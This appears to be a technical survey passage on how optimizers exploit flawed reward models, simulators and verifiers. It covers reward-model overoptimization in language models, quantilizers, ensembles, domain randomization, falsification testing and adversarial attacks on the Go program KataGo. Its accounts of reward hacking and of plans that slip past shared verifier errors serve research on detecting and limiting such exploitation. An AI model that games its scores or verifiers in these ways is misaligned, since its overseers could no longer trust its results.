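Researchers have studied optimization pressure most closely in language models. Developers train a network called a reward model on human comparisons to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to get high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as this optimization gets stronger.

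Human judgments were too expensive for this, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized answers against a small model and scored them with the large one. The true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

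The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d in the formula.

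Larger reward models and more data made the true reward fall less steeply. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be far too high or too low for another. Gao and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for divergence during training. The penalty made the true reward level off earlier, much as stopping training early would, and didn't improve the true reward at any given divergence.

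These models date from the GPT-3 era, but later work has found related patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted their results too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

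*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) asks how the achievable reward depends on both the data and the divergence. With M comparisons in the training data and a divergence limit of K, performance grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Beyond a certain point, more optimization doesn't help unless there is more data. Doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The formula fitted experiments with best-of-n sampling and another method, with an R² of 97% to 99%. These experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and smaller models to imitate it.

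### What carries over to world models

In all these experiments the score was wrong, whereas a faulty world model is wrong about what a plan causes. The limits for quantilizers and best-of-n sampling apply unchanged to complete plans, because their proofs don't depend on why the prediction is wrong. The curve also seems to keep its general shape. For example, Jiang and colleagues' planners did better and then worse in reality as their planning horizon grew.

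The formulas and constants for reward models don't carry over to world models, because errors in dynamics depend on the policy. Yu and colleagues' formula for the error in a policy's predicted value treats wrong dynamics as an error in the score at each step of a rollout, but the size of this error depends on what the policy would do afterwards. For example, a battery that is hotter than predicted does little harm if the policy lets it rest, but a lot if the policy keeps switching it. By contrast, a reward model's error for a given answer doesn't depend on how the language model came to write it.

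There is less evidence on limited search in models with wrong dynamics. Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, trained a model of a simulated robot arm on recordings of random movements. To keep a planner from exploiting the model where it is invalid, they added a second network that turns a short code into ten steps of movement like those in the recordings. The planner searches over codes instead of movements and picks the best one it can find. This keeps it near the recorded movements, as a support constraint does, but doesn't limit how much more likely it can make any one of them. Carey describes the method as an independent rediscovery of quantilization, though quantilization does set such a limit.

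### Stopping before the fall

An operator who can measure the true reward during training can stop when it starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule for operators who can't. The rule treats a reward function as a vector, with one number for each combination of situation and action, and requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the score and the true reward. Training stops as soon as the next step could make the policy worse under any reward function within θ of the score.

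In every simulated problem that Karwowski and colleagues tried, the rule prevented the true reward from falling. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The rule decides when to stop optimizing based on the worst reward function that θ allows, even if the true reward would have kept improving. Someone still has to supply a value for θ, and that value is as hard to justify as the worst-case error in the simulation lemma.

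### When a small divergence hides a large error

Whether a limit on KL divergence works depends on how common extreme errors are. An error distribution has a heavy tail if very large errors are much more common than under, say, a normal distribution. Suppose a policy follows the reference distribution 99% of the time and picks from the one in a billion plans that the model overrates most the other 1%. Its KL divergence from the reference distribution is only about 0.15.

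If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, these plans are overrated by about six, which raises the average predicted value by 0.06. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, where the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the same plans are overrated by more than 31,000, and the average predicted value rises by over 300. None of this gain is real if the errors are unrelated to the plans' true values.

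Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error has a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with no more real value than the reference policy, despite a penalty on divergence from it. When the tail is light, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high real value. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere.

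Nobody seems to have made the same measurement for the errors of world models. Some simulators' errors probably have heavy tails, because the errors multiply. For example, the simulated energy of the weight on a spring could grow 28-fold every cycle, so a few extra cycles would produce an enormous error. If the verifier outputs only the probability of meeting the specification, its error can't exceed one, so it can't have heavy tails. But a divergence limit can still be too weak, as the policy that caused blackouts 31% of the time shows.

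Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different limit in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Let μ(s, a) be how often a policy meets situation s and takes action a there. The chi-squared divergence from a reference policy is

χ² = average of [ μ(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 ],

where the average is over the situations and actions of the new policy. It uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it reacts strongly to rare choices that become much more common. For the policy above with a KL divergence of 0.15, χ² is about 100,000.

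Suppose that the score and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. If both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

real gain ≥ (1/r) · [ predicted gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a change of policy can shift the average error by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. The bound holds whenever that standard deviation is finite, which includes many heavy-tailed errors.

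In the million-action example, r is 0.95. Drawing from the top 10% gives a χ² of 9 and a guaranteed gain of about 0.8, while the real gain is 1.7. Drawing from the top 1% gives a χ² of 99 and no guarantee of any gain, although the real gain is 2.6. Choosing the action with the highest estimate gives a χ² of almost a million. The guaranteed gain is lower than the real gain, but an operator can calculate it from the predicted gain and quantities measured on the reference distribution.

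An optimizer can use the inequality by subtracting λ√χ² from a policy's predicted value. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the penalty strength as λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the score under the reference policy. When the score is less reliable (lower r), the penalty is larger, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

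Counting visited situations as well as actions also catches some sequences of actions that look harmless one step at a time. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, a traffic controller got a high score by making cars stop indefinitely on highway on-ramps. Drivers often brake on a ramp but rarely stay there. With a faulty world model, however, the operator would have to calculate χ² from the model's rollouts before running the policy, and those rollouts omit whatever the model omits, such as overheating.

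### Accepting the first plan that is good enough

A satisficer checks plans one at a time and accepts the first whose predicted value exceeds a threshold, rather than searching for the best plan. This also selects for errors. The effect is called the satisficer's curse, and a paper on investment decisions has the same title, *The Satisficer's Curse*.

Suppose that the plans' true values and the model's errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that the threshold is 2. About 8% of plans pass. The plans that pass have an average predicted value of 2.64 but an average true value of 1.32, and only about 18% of them are worth more than 2. As in the optimizer's curse, the chosen plan is worth less on average than the model predicted, even though nobody compared it with any other plan.

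Unlike the optimizer's curse, this disappointment doesn't grow with the number of plans available. If the satisficer draws its plans at random from a reference distribution, accepting the first that passes is the same as drawing at random from all those that would pass. The satisficer is then a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of plans that pass. Raising the threshold lowers q and weakens the guarantee. If the plans come from an AI that is trying to pass, the guarantee disappears, because the first plan to pass may be one that the reference distribution would almost never produce.

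A pass-or-fail verifier works the same way. In the earlier example, every schedule left too little backup power, and each had a 16% chance of passing by mistake. An operator who keeps submitting such schedules until one passes needs about six attempts on average.

### Is a limited optimizer still useful?

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was deliberately misleading. In one, a car has to climb out of a valley but gets points for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot gets points for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player can collect points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers imitated the best-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts, while a full optimizer trained on the score itself.

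The optimizer got high scores but did badly at the real task every time, and the quantilizers did better than it did. Compared with plain imitation of all the recordings, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The pinball data had just 380 recorded games, so the top 1% contained about four.

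Adam Jermyn makes a more general objection in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022). Suppose the reference distribution comes from a network trained to imitate people. The quantilizer can outperform the network only by choosing outputs that the network rarely produces, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to their rarity. If one plan in a million would solve a hard problem, finding one takes about a million draws and raises the limit on hidden harm a millionfold. Jermyn also doubts that this is a better use of computation than training a better network. A reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with unrestricted optimizers instead, and that they suit tasks that don't require very selective filtering.

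Grid scheduling might be such a task, since a schedule slightly better than usual is worth having. Even there, the reference distribution must be very safe. If the operator wants at most a 0.1% chance of a blackout per day with q = 0.01, the reference distribution must cause a blackout on at most one day in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence from records alone, the operator would need about 300,000 days without a blackout, or more than 800 years.

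A limit on each search also doesn't limit the total amount of search. If 50 suppliers each submit the best of 100 schedules drawn from the same distribution, and the operator runs the best of these, the result is a best-of-5,000 search. The bound on hidden cost rises from 100 to 5,000 times the reference's hidden cost, even though every supplier stayed within its limit.

*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) studies a search method that repeatedly draws candidates from a distribution, scores them and adapts the distribution to the results. If each round keeps only the top 10% and uses it as the next reference distribution, six rounds select the top one in a million of the original distribution. An operator who retrains an imitation network on a quantilizer's plans and then quantilizes again would be doing much the same thing, perhaps over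 several years and without noticing.

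## Are several models or randomized simulators harder to exploit than one?

An operator can require every plan to do well in several world models, instead of limiting the search. If a plan depends on one model's mistake, models without that mistake will predict that the plan fails.

Suppose an operator trains five neural networks on the same grid records, starting each from different random weights. Training fits all five to the recorded results, so their predictions for ordinary days tend to agree. The records contain little information about a schedule unlike any that operators have run, so the predictions for it depend more on the starting weights and tend to differ. MOPO and MOReL use this disagreement to estimate uncertainty. An operator can also train a policy in all five networks at once.

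### Training in an ensemble

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, tried this on six simulated robots, using a physics simulator in place of the real world. When they used only one network for a swimming robot, the policy's predicted return rose in each round of training while its real return fell. Testing the network on held-out recordings doesn't prevent this, because the policy moves away from the situations the recordings cover.

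Their method, ME-TRPO, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment, usually for 3,000 steps, and add the results to the data.
2. Train several networks on all the data. They differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the data.
3. Let the policy practice in rollouts, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step.
4. After every five updates, check in each network separately whether the policy has improved. Continue while it has improved in more than 70% of them. If it keeps failing this test, return to step 1.

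Suppose a worthless change to the policy has a 50% chance of looking like an improvement in each network. If the networks' errors are independent, the change passes the 70% test about 19% of the time with five networks and 2% of the time with 20. If all the networks make the same error, it passes every time, however many there are.

Real performance improved as Kurutach and colleagues increased the number of networks from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on the robots that were hardest to model. Their algorithm, ME-TRPO, matched methods that learn without a model while using about a hundredth of the real data.

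The method of combining the networks' predictions also mattered. When every step used their average or median, the policy still overfitted, and on a running robot its real performance fell late in training. The average of five networks is a single model with its own errors, which an optimizer can exploit.

Using one network for a whole rollout also left room for exploitation. If a trick earns a false reward of 100 in one network out of five, it adds 20 to the average, which may outweigh what it loses in the other four. If the network is chosen at random at every step, a trick that needs that network for ten steps in a row has about a one in ten million chance of getting it.

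*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) used an ensemble for planning instead. In its method, PETS, five networks each predict a probability distribution over the next state. Each distribution represents randomness in the system itself, while differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty. To make the networks differ more, PETS trains each one on its own random sample of the records, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them.

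The PETS planner tries many sequences of actions, simulates each with 20 rollouts spread across the networks, and picks the sequence with the highest average reward. It doesn't penalize disagreement between the networks. If four networks predict that a schedule will earn £100,000 and the fifth predicts a loss of £50,000, the average is £70,000, so the planner picks that schedule over one that all five predict will earn £60,000.

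PETS did best on three of four simulated tasks. Single probabilistic networks and ensembles of ordinary networks came close behind, and a single ordinary network did worst. So using probabilistic networks and using an ensemble both helped, but neither accounted for the whole gain. How the rollouts moved between networks made little difference, unlike in ME-TRPO. This may be because PETS, like Dream-MPC, plans again after every real observation and so has less time to build on one network's error.

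As in the WoVR experiments, higher real returns alone don't show how much of the gain came from reduced exploitation. Like MBPO, both methods collect new data with their latest policies, so the ensemble isn't their only protection against model errors.

### Errors that all the models share

Suppose that each model's error about a plan has variance s², and that the errors of any two models have correlation r. We can split each error into a shared part with variance rs² and a separate part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging K models leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the separate parts by K. The error of the average therefore has variance

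s² · [ r + (1 − r)/K ].

If r is 0.5, five models leave 60% of the variance, 20 models leave 52.5%, and no number of models leaves less than 50%.

The optimizer's curse depends on the standard deviation, which falls more slowly than the variance. If an optimizer compares 1,000 equally good plans in one model, the best-looking plan's score is too high by 3.24s on average. Averaging five models with r = 0.5 reduces this to about 2.51s, the same as for 100 plans in one model. Comparing ten times as many plans can therefore cancel the benefit of the four extra models.

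The disagreement between models also reflects only the errors they don't share. On average, the variance between their predictions is (1 − r)s². If r is 0.99, the spread is only a tenth of the typical error. To estimate r, the operator has to compare the predictions with reality.

Taking the lowest prediction instead of the average doesn't remove a shared error either. If five models all overrate a plan by about £50,000, the lowest prediction is still about £50,000 too high. The following example gives daily profits in thousands of pounds.

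| Schedule | Predictions of five models | Average | Lowest | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Very deep discharge | 20, 45, 70, 85, 105 | 65 | 20 | 30 |
| Rapid switching | 78, 79, 80, 81, 82 | 80 | 78 | 30 |

Ranking schedules by their lowest prediction protects the operator from the deep discharge, which the average would rank above the ordinary schedule. But rapid switching ranks first under both rules, because none of the models includes overheating. The models can share this error even without any records of rapid switching. For example, all five networks may extend the straight line that fits battery warming at low switching rates to high rates.

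Shared errors matter even more for a pass-or-fail check. Suppose five verifiers use different models, and each wrongly approves 1% of unsafe plans. If their mistakes are independent, an unsafe plan has a one in ten billion chance of passing all five. But if a tenth of each verifier's mistakes are shared by all five, the chance is at least one in 1,000. Among a million unsafe plans, about 1,000 would pass every check, and an optimizer needs to find only one of them.

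### Randomized simulators

Engineers can create many models from a hand-written simulator by changing its settings. In domain randomization, they vary properties such as friction, mass, delays or the appearance of objects while a policy trains. A policy that works only at one level of friction fails in most versions, so training favors policies that don't depend on that level.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the study of the gap between simulated and real robots to a 1995 paper by Nick Jakobi and colleagues, "Noise and the reality gap". By 2017, researchers had trained a policy to pivot a tool in a robot's gripper by randomizing friction and delays in simulation, and it worked on the physical robot.

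Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only crude simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They hoped that, with enough variety, the real world would look to the network like one more variation. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

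They also trained networks on images with no other objects on the table. When the target stood alone in the real images, these networks did nearly as well as the full method, with an average error of 1.5 cm compared with 1.3 cm. When the real images contained other objects, their error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Testing only with the target alone would have missed most of this weakness.

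In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI then used domain randomization for a much harder physical task, training a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. At the start of each rollout, they randomized physical settings such as mass (50% to 150% of its calibrated value) and friction (70% to 130%). They also added effects that the basic simulator lacked, including delays, looseness in the motors and small random pushes on the block.

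They trained separate policies with different parts of this variation removed and ran each one ten times on the physical hand.

| Simulators used in training | Median successful rotations in a row |
|---|---|
| All variations | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical settings | 2 |
| No added physical effects | 2 |
| No variations at all | 0 |

Varying friction and mass was not enough, because a policy trained without the added effects managed a median of only two rotations. The engineers had to know which kinds of effect were missing and write approximations of them. They also withheld the hand's touch sensor readings from the policy, because they couldn't simulate the sensors' noise well and the policy couldn't exploit errors in readings it never received.

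The policy had a memory, which let it adapt to the version of the simulator it was in. After five seconds, the researchers could tell in 80% of cases from the memory's contents whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Policies without a memory had a median of about 3.5 rotations on the physical hand. With variation, learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with three years in the basic simulator.

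Even with all the variations, the simulators overestimated the policy's performance. At least half the simulated trials reached the limit of 50 rotations, but only one of the ten physical trials did. A verifier that ran the policy in the same randomized simulators would have overestimated it too. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice of ranges, so that the simulated versions became more varied and difficult during training.

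### Training on the worst settings

Ordinary domain randomization maximizes the average return across simulator settings, so a policy can fail badly in a few settings if it does well enough in the rest. A worst-case planner considers only the most harmful setting, which can make it too cautious. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) takes a middle course by maximizing the average return over the fraction ε of settings where the policy does worst. Setting ε = 1 gives the ordinary average, and a value close to zero gives almost the worst case.

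In each round, EPOpt draws 240 settings at random and runs the policy once in each. With ε = 0.1, it then updates the policy using only the 24 runs with the lowest returns. Rajeswaran and colleagues began with ε = 1, which uses all 240 runs, because learning became unstable if they trained on only the worst runs before the policy had any success.

They tested policies for a simulated hopping robot across a grid of settings for mass, friction and other properties.

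| Settings used in training | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All settings | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on the worst 10% lowered the average return by 5% compared with training on all settings, but more than doubled the return at the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 5% lowered the average further and barely raised the return at the 5th percentile. Using many simulators instead of one improved the average return the most.

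Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a policy with the robot's torso mass fixed and the other properties varied, then tested it at other masses. It still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied in training too. So randomization can protect against some differences that were not varied in training. But the tests used the same simulator, whose equations already included torso mass. A process missing from the simulator, such as overheating, can change a plan's consequences in ways that no setting of friction or damping imitates.

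### An effect missing from every version

Randomization changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but leaves the equations the same. A grid operator can simulate a million versions of its batteries with different capacities, efficiencies and response times, but none of them will overheat if the simulator has no equation for temperature.

Engineers usually calibrate a simulator before randomizing it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that this helps the randomized versions cover the variation in the real world. But calibration, like randomization, works only on the equations that engineers have written. Andrychowicz and colleagues calibrated their simulated hand, but it had no screw holes, and the edge of an object sometimes caught in one on the physical hand. With a ball, the physical hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest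 that this may be because they hadn't varied the settings that govern rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to details such as screw holes.

Real data can shift the randomized settings closer to reality. Rajeswaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each setting after every trial in a target environment, which was also simulated. Ten rounds were enough to find the target's mass and friction, even though the initial distribution had made those values unlikely. However, if the simulator's equations omit the cause of a failure, the update can only favor the settings that best imitate its effects. For example, it might lower the estimated battery efficiency to fit the first signs of overheating, and the simulator might still predict no shutdown.

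Random disturbances can account for part of what the engineers don't know. Suppose each of a grid's 50 batteries has an independent 2% chance of failing on any day in the simulator. A policy trained there learns to keep some reserve, which helps whatever the cause of a failure. A reserve that covers five failures falls short on only about one simulated day in 2,000. But on the real grid, if the policy switches all 50 batteries rapidly in hot weather, they can all fail on the same afternoon. The simulated failures are independent of one another and of what the policy does, so they don't make rapid switching look worse.

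### A second simulator built on different code

Engineers can also test a policy in a simulator that another team wrote. If the policy gains speed from the way the first simulator handles collisions, it will probably lose that speed in one that handles them differently. The second simulator can reveal a bug that every randomized version of the first one contains. It won't reveal an error that both simulators share, such as treating soft fingertips as rigid.

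Andrychowicz and colleagues made a limited comparison of this kind for their vision network, which estimated the block's position from images. They trained it on images made with the game engine Unity and tested it on images from MuJoCo, a different program.

| Test images | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Unity, used in training | 3.1 mm | 2.7° |
| MuJoCo | 3.7 mm | 3.2° |
| Real cameras | 9.3 mm | 5.0° |

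Switching programs raised the position error only about a tenth as much as switching to real images did, and the rotation error less than a quarter as much. Some of the extra error on real images came from inaccurate measurements of the real block, so the second program revealed more of the network's own error than these fractions suggest. The comparison also tested only how the programs draw images, not how they simulate contact, and no optimizer was searching for images that would fool the network.

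The protection is also weaker if the optimizer can use the second simulator's results. If the operator keeps asking for new plans until one passes both simulators, they act as an ensemble, and the search selects for plans that exploit the errors they share.

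## Can a model's exploitable errors be found before anyone relies on it?

Penalties, ensembles and limits on search are meant to make a model's errors less harmful without locating them. An operator can also look for the errors, using the same kind of optimizer that might later exploit them.

Engineers call this kind of search falsification. They state a property that should always hold and look for a case where it doesn't. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding disturbances, such as bad weather or other traffic, that make a system violate its specification. A single such case, called a counterexample, proves the property false.

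Most of this work tests a controller and treats the simulator around it as correct. An operator worried about model exploitation has to test the simulator, or whatever world model the verifier uses. Both kinds of test use similar algorithms, but searching for a controller's failures inside a model can't reveal failures that the model leaves out.

### Testing a controller inside a model

Random tests are slow to find rare failures, so engineers score each run by how close it came to failing. For specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, a natural score is robustness. If the voltage must stay above 218 volts all day, robustness is the day's lowest voltage minus 218. A day that dips to 221 volts scores 3, and one that dips to 216 scores −2. The optimizer searches for the lowest score, and any run with a negative score is a counterexample.

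Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances step by step and receives a reward of log p for each one, where p is the disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a penalty that is larger the further the system was from failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the search favors the most probable run that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system designed to keep aircraft from colliding. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision in simulated encounters, and the results contributed to the case for certifying the system.

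Favoring likely cases makes more sense for weather than for plans, because records give a fair idea of how often heatwaves happen. An optimizer picks plans by predicted value, so it may choose a plan that no operator has ever used and run it every day.

### Testing the model against a reference

To find the model's own errors, testers need a reference, which is either the real system or a more detailed model. They can then proceed as follows:

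1. Choose a measure of disagreement between the model's prediction and the reference's result, and decide which plans the search may consider.
2. Search for plans that are likely to make the disagreement large.
3. Run those plans on the reference.
4. Record the predicted and actual results, and use them to guide the next round.
5. Repeat until the disagreement exceeds a set tolerance or the budget runs out.

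Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a measure that allows small differences in both value and timing. Two records agree if every value in either record differs by less than ε from some value in the other that occurs less than τ earlier or later. If ε is two volts and τ is two minutes, a predicted dip to 225 volts at 18:00 agrees with an actual dip to 224 volts at 18:01.

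Abbas and colleagues write this agreement as a temporal-logic property of two systems that receive the same inputs. Existing falsification tools can then search for an input that violates that property. Testers can estimate the smallest ε that covers every input by repeating the search with different tolerances. This estimate may be too low, because the search may have missed a worse input.

The direction of the disagreement also matters for a verifier. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes false alarms, where a simulator predicts failures that don't happen in reality, from false confidence, where it misses failures that do. A verifier rejects useful plans because of false alarms and approves harmful ones because of false confidence. For safety, testers should therefore search the plans that pass in the model for those that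 come closest to failing on the reference.

A loop designed to remove false alarms won't find a model's exploitable errors. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searches a neural network that stands in for a system model, then runs each predicted failure on the system model itself. If the failure doesn't occur there, the loop records it as spurious, excludes it and searches again. Because only predicted failures reach the system model, the loop can't catch an unsafe case that the network predicts is safe.

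Testers can find some errors without a trusted reference to compare the model against. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested the part of a commercial flight system that predicts an aircraft's path. They varied the waypoints and winds and looked for inconsistencies in the predicted paths. Their search found more failures than random sampling did, and those failures were more likely to occur. A similar check on a physics simulator could look for energy that appears from nowhere, and would probably have exposed the error behind Sims's twitching swimmers. But such checks can miss effects that a simulator leaves out, such as overheating, because the simulator can be consistent without them.

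### What the reference costs and what it misses

A search that needs 1,000 trials, each running a charging schedule for a day, would take almost three years on one real grid. The trials would also be dangerous, because the search picks plans that are likely to go wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that road testing likewise exposes other road users to the failures that testers hope to find.

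Testers can first search a model that takes little compute, then reserve physical trials for the most suspicious plans, such as those on which several neural networks disagree. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) combines searches in simulation with a small amount of data from the real system to predict failures that the simulation misses.

Smaller physical tests are safer but less informative. A single battery in a cool laboratory might survive rapid switching that would overheat 50 batteries packed into one container. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly note that results from scaled-down cars don't necessarily carry over to full-size vehicles.

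A detailed simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without hurting anyone. Comparing a simpler model with the simulator reveals where the two differ, but not the errors they share.

Using more simulators can even hide a correct warning. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs driving tests in three simulators and counts a failure as a real defect only if it occurs in all three, which is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms. But if the same rule were applied to three grid simulators and only one included overheating, it would dismiss the one correct prediction. Testers looking for model errors should treat such a disagreement as a reason to run a physical trial.

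### What a failed search shows

The search in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) stops when it finds a disagreement above the tolerance or runs out of iterations. If it runs out, there may be no such disagreement, or the search may have missed one.

For random tests, we can calculate what a lack of errors shows. Suppose a model is badly wrong about a fraction p of the plans in the test distribution. The chance that n independent tests all miss these plans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

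p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 3,000 random tests find no error, testers can be 95% confident that the model is badly wrong about at most one plan in 1,000.

This calculation explains why road tests alone can't establish that self-driving cars are safe. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million kilometers, the cars would have to drive about 300 million kilometers without a death to show that they were at least as safe.

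The bound gives little assurance about a plan that an optimizer chooses. In the earlier example of a million actions, the model was badly wrong about exactly one in 1,000, and the optimizer picked one of those. If the model were badly wrong about only ten actions, 3,000 random tests would miss all ten about 97% of the time, and the optimizer would still almost always pick one of them. If it were badly wrong about only one, testers would have to try 950,000 different actions to have a 95% chance of finding it.

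But a test is more useful if it samples the plans the optimizer would pick. Testers can let the optimizer search the model exactly as it will in practice, run the plan it picks on the reference, and repeat this under conditions drawn at random from those it will face. The 3/n bound then applies to the optimizer's choices, so after 60 rehearsals without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the chosen plan fails at most 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure.

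These rehearsals lose their value if the optimizer later gets stronger. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits the model, and such a plan always ranks first when the optimizer finds it. An optimizer that compares 1,000 random plans finds one about 1% of the time, so 60 rehearsals have a 55% chance of showing no failure. If the operator then lets the optimizer compare a million plans, it will almost always find a plan that exploits the model.

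The test also has to cover the plans that the later optimizer can choose. If testers describe each schedule by one charging rate per hour, their search can't include schedules that switch the battery ten times an hour, which an optimizer that sets a new rate every minute can produce. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that describing inputs with a limited number of parameters restricts the search. Their tool uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. They call the method "best effort" because its chance of finding an existing violation approaches certainty only as the search continues without limit.

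The number of simulations isn't a reliable measure of a search's strength either. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) asked language models to find inputs that make simulated systems violate their specifications. One specification required a vehicle's speed to stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds. A language model that knew the inputs were the throttle and the brake needed 1.4 simulations on average, because it could infer that it should press the throttle and not the brake. On six specifications, the tool succeeded with its first simulation in every run. These tests searched for system failures rather than model errors, but a planner that knows a lot about batteries might also find an exploit on its first attempt, after thousands of random tests had missed it.

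### Exploits in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, shows how long a serious error can go unnoticed in a very strong system. Its developer published it in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals have used it to practice and analyze games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position but couldn't inspect the network's weights.

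The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. When the researchers prohibited such passes, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had taken. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attack also worked against the unpatched program, even when KataGo examined millions of positions before each move.

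KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Wang and colleagues broke a version released in May 2023, after five months of this training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) broke later versions and tried two defenses of their own. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table gives win rates for attackers that use the ring exploit.

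| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | No look-ahead | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
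| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The original KataGo was much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. When it searched ten million, it needed more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and still lost most of its games to the attacker. The attacker isn't a good Go player, since human amateurs can beat it.

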